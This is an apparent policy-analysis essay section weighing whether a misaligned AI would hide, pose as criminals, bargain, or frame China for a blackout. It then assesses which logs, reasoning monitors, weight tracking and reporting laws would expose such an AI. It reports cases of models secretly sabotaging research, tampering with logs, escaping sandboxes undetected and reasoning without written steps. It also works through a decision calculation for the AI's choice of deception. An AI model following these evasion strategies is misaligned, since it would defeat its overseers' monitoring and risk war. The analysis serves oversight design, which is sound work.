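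## Would the AI do better to stay hidden or use another disguise?

Posing as a state makes sense for a misaligned AI that wants to survive only if it works better than the AI's quieter options. If an agent had framed China for the blackout, investigators could expose the agent by asking American AI companies a few questions. They would have had no reason to ask if the agent had left the power grid alone.

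There is little direct evidence about how hard people would look for an AI under each disguise, so the comparison below is inferred from how they treat human attackers.

| Option | Who investigates | How hard they look | What the AI keeps if it succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause no visible incident | The developer's own staff and monitoring programs | Routinely, with nothing particular to look for | Its computing power, its access and its other options |
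| Pass as cybercriminals | The victim, police and hired security companies | Often lightly, unless the damage is severe | Stolen money and machines |
| Pass as a customer or employee | Cloud companies, payment companies and employers | Lightly, mostly at the start | Rented chips or a job, as long as it pays its bills or does the work |
| Bargain openly | The developer and probably its government | Very hard, because the AI has identified itself | Whatever people promise and then deliver |
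| Pose as a hostile state | Intelligence agencies, the military and the best private analysts | As hard as they can | Its surviving copies and a quarrel between governments |

### Causing no visible incident

An AI on its developer's machines already has chips, electricity and permission to use them. It could secretly divert some of that computing power to its own work, which researchers call a rogue deployment. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* discusses METR's 2026 study of this danger inside AI companies and explains that a model might do this because training rewards models for convincing people they have solved a problem. METR found that agents facing its hardest tasks routinely tried to cheat.

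A hidden AI could also interfere with its developer's research. In one of Anthropic's test scenarios, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly disabled part of a training experiment and let the run look successful. It didn't admit this until the testers asked directly, but an AI that confesses when asked can stay hidden only until someone thinks to ask. Several other models interfered without permission but disclosed it.

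Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organization Apollo Research, grade cases in which people lose control of an AI by how much harm they do and how hard they are to stop. The mildest grade covers events below the economic threshold American agencies use for a national-level event. An AI that blacked out the Northeast would cross that threshold on the first night. A hidden AI would try to keep the damage below it while making itself harder to remove.

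An AI that hides successfully may still gain nothing by it, because companies replace their models. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* illustrates this with a fictional model called CoCo-Q. In March 2028, CoCo-Q wants power and knows of several security holes in its data center, but it judges that none offers a good enough chance of success to justify the risk of getting caught. It quietly sabotages some safety research without being caught and otherwise does its job. In December the company deploys a more capable model, which eventually takes over and may not share CoCo-Q's goals at all.

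### Passing as a criminal, a customer or an employee

An AI that left its developer's machines would have to find computing power elsewhere and keep paying for it. METR analyzed this danger in 2024 under the name "rogue replication". *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a review that draws on METR's work, says such an agent must be able to earn money, acquire computers, install and maintain copies of itself, and adapt when defenders respond. The review warns that shutting down servers would no longer stop an AI that could do all this reliably.

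So far, models' ability to replicate has grown much faster than any sign that they are inclined to do so. When the review appeared in August 2025, GPT-5 had a time horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, far below the weeks that replication would require, according to the review. The 27 hours METR reported in November 2026 is nearly twelve times as long, but still short of weeks. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) cites AISI's finding that models' measured ability to replicate rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. AISI saw no model try to replicate spontaneously. Agents have tried to copy themselves in other controlled tests, but usually because something in the scenario prompted them.

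An escaped agent could steal the money or machines it needed. Police would have trouble giving the theft much attention, since the FBI's complaint center received about 860,000 reports of internet crime in 2024 alone. The agent may also be mistaken for a tool of human criminals. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* predicts that even people with few resources may soon be able to release self-replicating agents. Investigators who found an escaped agent would then look for a person who had released it. That would also be misattribution, but it would not bring in foreign intelligence agencies or create a risk of war.

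An AI that stole to pay for chips would have less to fake than a state does when posing as a criminal, because the AI really would want the money. In 2017, Russian military hackers released NotPetya, malware that looked like ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Analysts soon noticed that it had no working way to restore the files, so its makers probably did not want the money.

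Criminals lose this protection when they do too much damage. In May 2021, a ransomware attack led Colonial Pipeline to shut down the largest fuel pipeline in the United States for several days. Within about a week, the gang announced that it was closing, and a month after the attack the Justice Department had recovered more than $2 million of the ransom. An AI that caused a deadly blackout would not be treated lightly even if it looked like a criminal gang.

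The AI might not need to break the law. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) describes an agent that does paid work online, receives the money in a digital wallet and pays for its own computing. When it has saved enough, it rents another machine and starts a copy of itself, which keeps its own earnings. The cloud company's fraud staff would be best placed to notice, but they mostly look for stolen cards and unpaid bills.

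However, the agent would need a substantial income to keep operating. At the hourly cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's practice break-ins, one agent working around the clock would cost about $96,000 a year, roughly the salary of a junior American programmer. An agent running its own weights would pay for chips rather than OpenAI's service, so its costs could be quite different.

North Koreans have held such jobs under false identities. In 2025, an American court sentenced an Arizona woman to eight and a half years in prison for helping them get remote work at more than 300 American companies. She kept company laptops at her home so that the workers appeared to be in the United States. An AI might need similar help to pass identity checks, and any helper could report it. But an employer who discovers a fake programmer will usually just fire the programmer, which is much milder than a national manhunt.

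### Bargaining openly

Instead of deceiving anyone, the AI could reveal itself and ask for something, such as a promise not to delete it. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, uses a standard model of bargaining to explain when rivals settle and when they fight. Two sides dispute a pot of resources worth 1. Side A would win a war with probability p, and the war would destroy a share d of the pot. By fighting, A can therefore expect

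p × (1 − d)

and B can expect (1 − p) × (1 − d). If p is 0.5 and d is 0.2, each side expects 0.4. Any split that gives both sides more than 0.4 is better for both than war, because they share the 0.2 that the war would have destroyed.

Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, argues that humans and AIs would often fail to reach such deals. They might disagree about who would win. If each side in the example put its own chance of winning at 70%, each would expect 0.56 from fighting, and no split of 1 can give both that much. Such disagreement is likely because AI abilities are hard to measure and humans and AIs have never fought a war. Some leaders might not even see an AI as something they could bargain with.

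AIs also keep getting stronger. People who made a deal today could expect the AIs to demand better terms later, so they might prefer to attack while they could still win. The AIs might foresee this and strike first. An off switch would be especially hard to compromise on, because an AI that accepted one would immediately have less power to enforce the rest of the deal.

Goldstein's argument concerns AIs that together have about as much power as humanity. A single escaped agent could hardly threaten war, but it might still have something to offer. Redwood Research discusses deals with AIs like CoCo-Q that have less than a 1% chance of gaining significant control of the future. Such an AI could prove that it was misaligned, point out security holes or stop sabotaging research that would make its successors safer. In return, the company could donate to a foundation that would act for the AI,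 since an AI cannot enforce a contract in court.

The AI would have good reason to doubt the offer. Researchers often put models in invented situations to see how they behave, so a real offer might look like another test. In Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?*, the law professor Peter Salib says that an AI that admits to scheming risks having its developer modify it or keep it out of use. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* (2026) proposes rules that would let models trust a company's honest offers. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned ais* recommends deals that both sides can complete soon, so that the AI doesn't have to rely on a promise about the distant future.

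Transformer also describes an experiment by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish of Anthropic. They offered Claude 3 Opus the chance to object to tasks it did not want to do, along with a donation of up to $4,000 to causes it chose. Claude accepted the offer more than 75% of the time. But the money changed its behavior no more than the chance to take its objection directly to Fish did. The experiment suggests that a model may use an honest way to object if it has one. But declining a task is a much smaller step than revealing an escape, so the result is little evidence of what an escaped agent would do.

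Governments might also refuse to negotiate. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) models bargaining with an AI that does not care about people. If the AI has strong bargaining power, people end up below the model's baseline even when the AI depends on them completely. But officials would probably listen before refusing. Smith and colleagues report that players in the second turn of Robot Insurgency wanted to understand the silent agents' motives in order to communicate with them.

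An AI that framed China would give up the option of negotiating, at least for a while, because negotiating would reveal that China was innocent. If it tried later, it would be asking people to trust its promises after deceiving them.

### What posing as a state puts at risk

An AI that poses as China attracts the attention of intelligence agencies, which can check the disguise against messages they intercept from Beijing. If it posed as a criminal gang instead, the investigators might never see those messages.

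If officials responded to the blackout by ordering the kind of emergency shutdown that players wanted in Robot Insurgency, the AI could also lose some of its machines before anyone suspected it.

War would threaten much more, because AI still depends on people. In her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra points out that if every human died, AIs would need swarms of robots just to keep the power on and the buildings standing. To grow, they would also have to mine quartz, make chips and build new power plants. No existing AI population is "self-sufficient", Cotra's term for one that could do all this.

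In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Cotra thinks it is more likely than not that AI will no longer need humans within ten years. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has covered robotics, gives this less than a 10% chance within 20 years. He notes that today's robots lack the dexterity and durability of human bodies, and that much of what chip workers know is not in any textbook. If everyone in the chip industry disappeared, he thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra expects companies to train AIs on such work because automating it would be profitable.

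The dispute matters less for a war in the next few years, when AI would probably still need human workers even on Cotra's forecast. A war over Taiwan would be particularly damaging because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips. The forum post *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* cites one estimate that other manufacturers would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC. Another, much gloomier estimate is that world production of microprocessors would fall to the level of the early 2000s for perhaps 15 years.

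Even a nuclear war would probably leave the AI with human opponents, and it could cut off the AI's power supply. Michael Vermeer, who worked on Robot Insurgency, led a separate RAND team that studied whether AI could cause human extinction. He writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that launching all of the world's more than 12,000 nuclear warheads would probably leave survivors.

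Some AIs might accept these risks. A model that its developer will delete on Friday loses little if a war destroys its data center on Saturday. An agent that needs only two more days to finish a task has no use for the chips that Taiwan will make next year. A model like CoCo-Q, whose main problem is its successor, could benefit from a chip shortage that delayed the successor's training, as long as its own data center survived.

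### A break-even calculation

An example with invented numbers shows how large the gain from a false accusation would have to be. Suppose hiding fails 30% of the time and is worth 100 to the AI if it succeeds. Posing as a state fails 50% of the time and is worth 100 plus x if it succeeds, where x is the gain from divided defenders minus the expected war damage. Failure is worth zero in both cases. Hiding then has an expected value of 70, so posing as a state is better only if x is more than 40.

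Hiding is then worth 0.7 × 100, or 70, on average. Posing as a state is better only if

0.5 × (100 + x) > 70

so x must be more than 40. The quarrel between governments has to add at least 40% to the value of surviving, just to make up for the greater chance of getting caught.

Changing one or two of the assumptions moves this threshold a long way:

| Change | Posing wins if x is more than |
|---|---|
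| None | 40 |
| The AI faces shutdown, so hiding fails 60% of the time | −20 |
| The AI needs only a few days, so hiding fails 10% of the time and posing 20% | 12.5 |
| Investigators get better, so posing fails 65% of the time | 100 |
| The AI hides first, and can switch to posing in half the cases where hiding would fail | 65 |

A threshold of −20 means that an AI facing shutdown might pose as a state even if the quarrel did it some harm. A short deadline also makes hiding easier, which weakens it as a reason to pose as a state. The last row assumes that a late switch works as often as an early one. The threshold rises there because an AI that starts by hiding can still cause a blackout later, but it cannot easily go back to being unnoticed after a blackout.

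x already includes the risk of war. Suppose the quarrel would add 60 if there were no war, and a war would leave the AI with nothing. Posing would still be better than hiding as long as the chance of war after a successful deception was below 12.5%. In the previous section's invented example, war followed an accusation 3.6% of the time, so posing would be better. If the quarrel added only 45, hiding would be slightly better at the same 3.6%.

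This calculation assumes that the AI values every extra unit equally. Redwood Research points out that a misaligned AI might have aims that are fairly easy to satisfy. If 100 units already give it everything it wants, it gains nothing of value from the quarrel, and hiding is always better in the original example. The calculation also covers only an AI that chooses its disguise, not unintended misattribution.

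Posing is also more likely to fail if the developer wants to delete the model because it suspects scheming, since the developer will probably check that model's logs as soon as the grid fails. The failure rate might then be 75%, and x would have to be more than 60 even though hiding fails 60% of the time. A model facing routine retirement has just as little to gain from hiding, but its developer has no particular reason to suspect it.

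## Which monitoring would reveal the AI?

Small improvements in detection can make posing as a state much less attractive to an AI. In the invented break-even example, when the chance of exposure rose from 50% to 65%, a quarrel between governments had to be worth two and a half times as much to the AI to justify the deception.

The records that could expose an AI range from its developer's, which are closest to the AI, to those of the power company whose grid failed, which are among the most distant. Some monitoring could stop an attack before the power fails. Other records only help people work out afterward what happened, but they are still useful if officials see them before retaliating against China.

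### The developer's logs and network

An agent that runs on its developer's machines can reach a power company only through the developer's network. The developer can record the agent's commands and, separately, every connection that leaves the network. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents sometimes tried to tamper with their own logs, although OpenAI says no attempt it observed changed what its monitors see. An agent would have to break into other equipment to falsify the connection records as well.

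If the agent isn't hiding, as in unintended misattribution, searching the developer's records for the victim's internet address might be enough to find it. An agent mimicking a Chinese unit would probably attack through a chain of other computers, and the developer's records would show only the first one. Investigators would then need records from that computer's owner. An agent fabricating intelligence might send only a few forged messages, which are easy to miss in an AI company's ordinary traffic.

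In response to the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI is limiting its research computers' outgoing connections to a short list of approved destinations. Its riskiest tests are now allowed to reach the internet only through a service that supplies stored copies of pages. Two independent layers of network controls enforce these limits, so an agent that defeats one still faces the other. OpenAI is also adding tripwires, decoys that raise an alarm when an agent touches them.

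Independent layers matter because a capable agent may attack the monitoring itself. On July 19, OpenAI's agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. Those credentials would have been very useful to an agent that wanted to erase its tracks.

Ordinary security alarms can catch a careless agent. AISI once gave a model a hacking test that a configuration mistake had made impossible. The model tried persistently to cheat, even running code on an outside service to get at AISI's testing systems, which set off AISI's security alert. An agent posing as a military hacking unit would presumably be more careful.

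### The model's written reasoning

Most current models work through a problem in text, called a chain of thought, before they act. A second AI can read this text and alert staff to signs of deception or sabotage. The chain of thought is the record most likely to reveal a motive. A connection log might show that an agent attacked a power company, while the chain of thought might show that it chose Chinese tools so that Washington would blame China. In *Loss of Oversight*, Taylor (2026) counts such text among the most compelling evidence for persuading decision-makers to act. A president who doubted a list of internet addresses might believe the agent's own explanation of its plan.

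Reading the AI's reasoning should work best against deliberate mimicry, which takes weeks of planning. It could also expose fabricated intelligence, since a forger has to think about what each government will believe. If the misattribution is unintended, the reasoning would reveal the attack but contain nothing about blaming China.

Before July 2026, OpenAI monitored models' reasoning mainly when its staff used them for coding, not in research tests like the one that went wrong. It now aims to cover every model that has access to tools, and to notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor finds something worrying. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false alarm, the company expects them to pause the activity. In June, on-call staff let a test continue after an alert, so the new default of pausing may matter more than the extra monitoring.

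OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible because the agents wrote openly about their attempts to deceive the graders. But the company reached this judgment after studying the incident, and an agent plotting against a government would have more reason to keep its plans out of what it writes.

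In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report on AISI's pre-release tests of models. They find that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Ifeng (凤凰网), reports that AISI measured how hard a mathematics problem a model could solve without writing out any steps. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while no model in earlier tests had got beyond about six minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when researchers told them to, though they still had trouble keeping this up over tens of thousands of words.

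These results leave some hope of catching deliberate mimicry. A campaign lasting weeks takes far more thought than a 40-minute problem, and it would produce more text than the models could reliably censor. But an AI might divide the work into steps small enough to need no writing, and results from mathematics problems may not carry over to plotting. The researchers also told the models what to omit, so the test doesn't show how often a model would leave things out unprompted.

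OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* found that monitors that see only a model's actions did far worse than those that read its reasoning. AISI used an action-only monitor when it had models try to escape from simulated sandboxes, closed environments that limit what a model can reach. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts that Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of its runs, so undetected escapes probably made up about one in six of all its runs. AISI was testing a pre-release version with its safeguards off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions, which is mildly reassuring because blacking out a region would presumably require complicated actions too.

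Ordinary progress in AI seems to cause much of the decline in how well written reasoning can be monitored. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Jeffrey Wang and colleagues, reports that models that are better at predicting text can solve more problems without writing anything down. It also reports that reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can give a model more control over what it writes. Wang and colleagues call their measures imperfect, but they expect written reasoning to become harder to monitor as models become more intelligent. OpenAI published the paper less than three months after announcing a plan that relies heavily on written reasoning.

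Finding nothing suspicious in a model's reasoning after a blackout is little evidence that the model was uninvolved if the monitoring was already failing. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) describes five conditions that must all hold for such monitoring to work. One is that the monitor catches the harm, which it may miss if it is too weak or colludes with the model it is watching. The paper proposes an indicator for each condition, and a developer that wanted officials to trust a clean result could share those indicators with them too.

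Outsiders can't easily do this monitoring. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), OpenAI gives its customers only summaries of its models' reasoning, and several Anthropic models omit the reasoning by default. Developers could also examine the computations inside a model, but Taylor considers the methods for doing so too immature to replace reading the model's written reasoning. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* also lists the messages that agents send each other as something to monitor. At OpenAI, much of the coordination behind the attack took place in those messages.

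### Where the weights are

An AI that leaves its developer's machines has to copy out its weights, which for a leading model are a very large file. In May 2025, Anthropic said it had begun to limit how fast data could leave the systems that hold its weights. If the limit were one megabyte a second, copying out two terabytes of weights would take about 23 days. A transfer that long might well attract attention, although an agent that could disable the limit would need much less time.

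If a developer tracking its model's weights knew that a copy had left in early January, investigators would have an AI on their list of suspects and a particular model to study. This would help in all three variants, although tracking weights would not show who had blacked out the Northeast.

Developers may not know where all the copies of their models are. OpenAI reported that it had shut down the family of models behind the Hugging Face attack by July 23, but then found another, little-used version and shut it down on July 29. All of these copies were on the company's own systems, where they should be easiest to find. OpenAI has since moved them to restricted storage.

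Tracking is useless for models that anybody can download, and it could strengthen a false accusation. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, Chinese hackers steal the model, which secretly helps them. A record of that theft would make China look guilty of anything the stolen copy did next.

### Who rents the chips and who sent the agent

Cloud companies know who rents their chips, how those customers pay and how much computing they use. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) recommends that governments and companies share more information, including information about computing resources. A new customer with a doubtful identity and dozens of powerful chips would be a good lead after a blackout.

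This check would mostly help against deliberate mimicry, because an agent keeping up a disguise for weeks needs computing power that its developer can't see. The check would miss an agent still running on its developer's machines, since that agent rents nothing. It would also miss an agent that used stolen computers or rented from a cloud company that asked few questions.

Rules designed for other purposes may also miss an escaped agent. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identities of foreign customers and report those training large models. An escaped agent would be running a model, which takes far fewer chips than training one, and it could pose as an American.

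An AI agent connecting to a website would present an identifier, a code naming its developer or operator, so that the website would know whom to contact if something went wrong. If the misattribution were unintended, the agent might still present its identifier during the attack because its software attached one to every request. An agent mimicking a hostile state would remove the identifier or present one belonging to a Chinese company. Digital signatures can prevent simple forgery, but an agent may steal a genuine signing key, and OpenAI's agents were good at finding other people's credentials.

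Identifiers would be more reliable inside a developer's own network, but a shared login can't show which of a thousand agents used it. OpenAI had given its agents such a login for the service that they turned into a message board. It removed the shared login from new research work in July.

### What the victim and the government can find out

The power company would have copies of the malicious software, the commands sent to its control systems and the addresses those commands came from. The pace of the attack might suggest an AI, since people can't type several commands a second or try hundreds of approaches at once. But the Hugging Face case suggests that these records alone wouldn't be enough to tell an escaped agent from one that Chinese officers had deployed.

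Attackers sometimes destroy these records. The intruders who cut the power in Ukraine in 2015 also wiped some of the power companies' computers, so a utility should store copies of its logs somewhere an intruder can't reach. If an AI fabricates intelligence, there may be no break-in to record. The closest thing to a log is then the history of the forged report, such as who received it first and through which channel.

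A government could speed up the comparison that OpenAI and Hugging Face made by luck. It could send server names, stolen credentials and the fingerprints of malicious files from the blackout to every large AI developer, and each could search its logs the same day. This would require a contact list, an agreed format and legal permission, preferably arranged before any crisis. The government's analysts would also need AI models that don't refuse to examine an attack, as commercial models did when Hugging Face asked.

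A developer that answered "no match" might be wrong, or might be protecting itself. Somani and colleagues note that detection depends on evaluations before release and on developers' own monitoring, with limited independent checking. They also find no clear threshold at which a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. When the stakes are this high, government analysts would therefore need access to a company's logs to examine them themselves.

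### Suspecting an AI before blame settles

Nobody will send that request on the first day unless an AI is already a suspect. The indications-and-warning method could help identify it as one. American intelligence analysts developed the method during the Cold War to anticipate missile launches and troop deployments. They listed what an enemy would probably do before attacking, then watched for it.

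Tkeshelashvili and colleagues adapt the method to loss of control. An indicator is a behavior that could signal movement toward loss of control, and an indication is documented evidence that an AI system has behaved that way. Their indicators are scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorized acquisition of resources, competent pursuit of the wrong goal, and gradual drift from intended behavior.

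Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also propose warning levels from 0 to 5, but don't take a position on the current level. At level 1, the behavior appears only in research or controlled tests. Isolated incidents in deployed products raise the level to 2, and several research findings about the same indicator can do so too. Level 3 includes repeated incidents, or two or more indicators in the same system. At level 4, incidents are widespread, and there is evidence of strategic concealment and measurable harm. At level 5, the mechanisms for controlling the AI have failed and the harm is large-scale.

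They designed this to warn of loss of control, and using it to prevent a false accusation extends their idea. Suppose an American lab had reported, four days before the blackout, that one of its models was reaching computers it had no permission to use. That indication of unauthorized resource acquisition would be on file when the grid failed. Investigators who found Chinese tools would then have a specific alternative to China and a company to call. They could also learn from a developer log, which couldn't change their minds if they had completely ruled out an AI. A general warning level would be less useful because it wouldn't point to any particular model.

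The OpenAI case shows a weakness in the levels. By early July, the company had seen agents reach the internet without permission and take control of an internal service. Because this happened in research and testing, the scheme might have put the danger at only level 1 or 2 a few days before the agents attacked another company. An early-warning scheme should probably give more weight to incidents in the lab, since unreleased models can be more capable than released ones and companies may test them with safeguards off.

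False alarms could also lead officials to ignore later warnings. Stix and colleagues warn that without an agreed definition of loss of control, people could miss early warnings or raise false alarms over minor events.

### Reporting deadlines

The law now requires developers to report some incidents, but the deadlines are long for a crisis. Pozza, Scott and White, in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, compare the 72 hours New York will allow from January 1, 2027, with California's 15 days under SB 53. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* adds that California allows only 24 hours if there is an imminent threat to the public. The statute defines that threat as an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, which a winter blackout would pose.

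In California, the reporting deadline runs from when the developer discovers the incident. In New York, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), it runs from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. A company therefore can't delay the deadline by never reaching a formal conclusion.

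Neither law's reporting deadline runs from the start of the attack. If both laws had applied to the Hugging Face break-in, and the deadlines had run from July 20, when OpenAI found the match, New York's would have fallen on July 23 and California's on August 4. OpenAI went public on July 21, before either deadline. Most of the delay came earlier, in the nine days between the first break-in and the match. If a developer took that long to suspect its own model after a blackout, officials might not learn the truth until the tenth day, even with a duty to report within 24 hours. A government can retaliate sooner than that. In 1964, President Johnson ordered air strikes on the same day as the supposed North Vietnamese attack.

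The most useful report would come before the blackout, when the agent had gone missing but hadn't hurt anyone. California may not require a report at that point, because SB 53 covers loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases the risk of catastrophe. New York has adopted some of California's key definitions.

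The reports may also contain too little detail. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* lists what a New York report must include: the date, why the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved a developer's internal use of a model. Investigators would still have to ask for server names and other details they could match. Members of the public, including victims and outside researchers, can file reports too. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* says the duty to report applies to developers of the most advanced models regardless of revenue, but only if they develop, deploy or operate the model at least partly in New York.

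A report has to reach the federal government to affect a decision about China. New York's reports go to an office in the state's Department of Financial Services, and California's go to its Office of Emergency Services. The California statute, as the legal website Counsel Stack reproduces it, provides for state officials to pass reports to the federal government after considering trade secrets and national security. It also exempts the reports from public-records requests. Confidentiality may make companies more candid, but it would keep the Chinese government from seeing the evidence.

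### A copy that nobody is logging

An escaped agent would be hardest to identify if it were running on stolen or rented computers abroad. No developer would see its transcripts or reasoning, and the reporting laws would help only if a developer had noticed the escape. Somani and colleagues describe a similar difficulty with openly available models, which people can use and modify with little oversight.

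Investigators would have to work backward from the power company, through a chain of relays, to a machine running the model. That machine could be nearly as informative as a developer log, because it would hold the weights, which investigators could compare with known models, and probably the agent's notes and instructions. Orders from a Chinese officer would support the accusation, while notes showing that the agent had set its own aims would be strong evidence against it. The outside computer that OpenAI's agents used as a base was similarly revealing.

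But the agent could wipe the machine and continue elsewhere, or the machine might be in a country that refused to help. A mimic could also plant forged orders from Beijing. Taylor warns that future AI systems may store their memories in forms that people can't easily read, in which case investigators would learn less even from an intact machine. If a developer had noticed the weights leaving, its record of that might be the best evidence available.

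### Records that a rival would believe

If Washington wrongly blamed China for the blackout and an American company's logs showed that its own agent was responsible, American officials could inspect the logs themselves. Beijing would have good reason to accept the logs because they would clear China. The matter would be much harder to settle if an American company's agent blacked out Shanghai and Chinese officials suspected the US military. The company could offer transcripts showing that nobody had ordered the attack, but Beijing might assume that the company or the US government had forged them.

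A developer could make its logs much harder to forge later by publishing a fingerprint of them every hour. The fingerprint is a short code that would change if anyone altered the logs. If the developer released a log after the attack, anyone could recalculate the code and compare it with the published one. A match would show that nobody had edited the log since the code was published, but not that the log was complete or accurate to begin with.

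Chinese investigators could also compare the transcripts with their own records of the attack. A close match would be good evidence that the company's machines had carried it out, but not that the AI had acted without orders, because a military that had used those machines could have faked transcripts with the right details. If the company had published the fingerprints before anyone knew of the blackout, the Americans would have had to prepare any cover story in advance. A suspicious official could still believe they had done so, but that theory would be more elaborate.

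The Chinese government would probably want its own experts to examine the complete records. Even the outside researchers who studied OpenAI's transcripts had only limited access. An American company would find it difficult to give Chinese officials more, since complete records could reveal how its best models work.

### How the measures compare

These ratings are inferences from how each measure works, because no published study has tested any of them against an AI that was trying to frame a state.

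| Measure | Deliberate mimicry | Unintended misattribution | Fabricated intelligence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer logs and control of outgoing connections | Good | Very good | Limited, because the traffic may be small | The agent may have left or altered the logs |
| Monitoring of written reasoning | Good, but declining | Good for detecting the attack | Good, but declining | Models increasingly reason without writing |
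| Protection and tracking of weights | Helps put an AI on the list of suspects | The same, if a copy has left | The same, if a copy has left | Anyone can run an openly available model |
| Checks by cloud companies | Some help | Little, if the agent is still with its developer | Some help | Stolen computers and false identities |
| Identifiers for agents | Poor, and possibly misleading | Good, if the agent keeps its identifier | Poor | An agent can remove or steal them |
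| Victims' records | May point to the wrong state | Good for showing that an AI attacked | Little, if there was no break-in | They rarely show who gave the orders |
| Rapid government analysis | Good, if developers have matching records | Very good, if developers have matching records | Some help in tracing the forgery | Officials have to suspect an AI first |
| Indications and warning | Some help | Good, if the lab reports early signs | Some help | False alarms and unreported signs |
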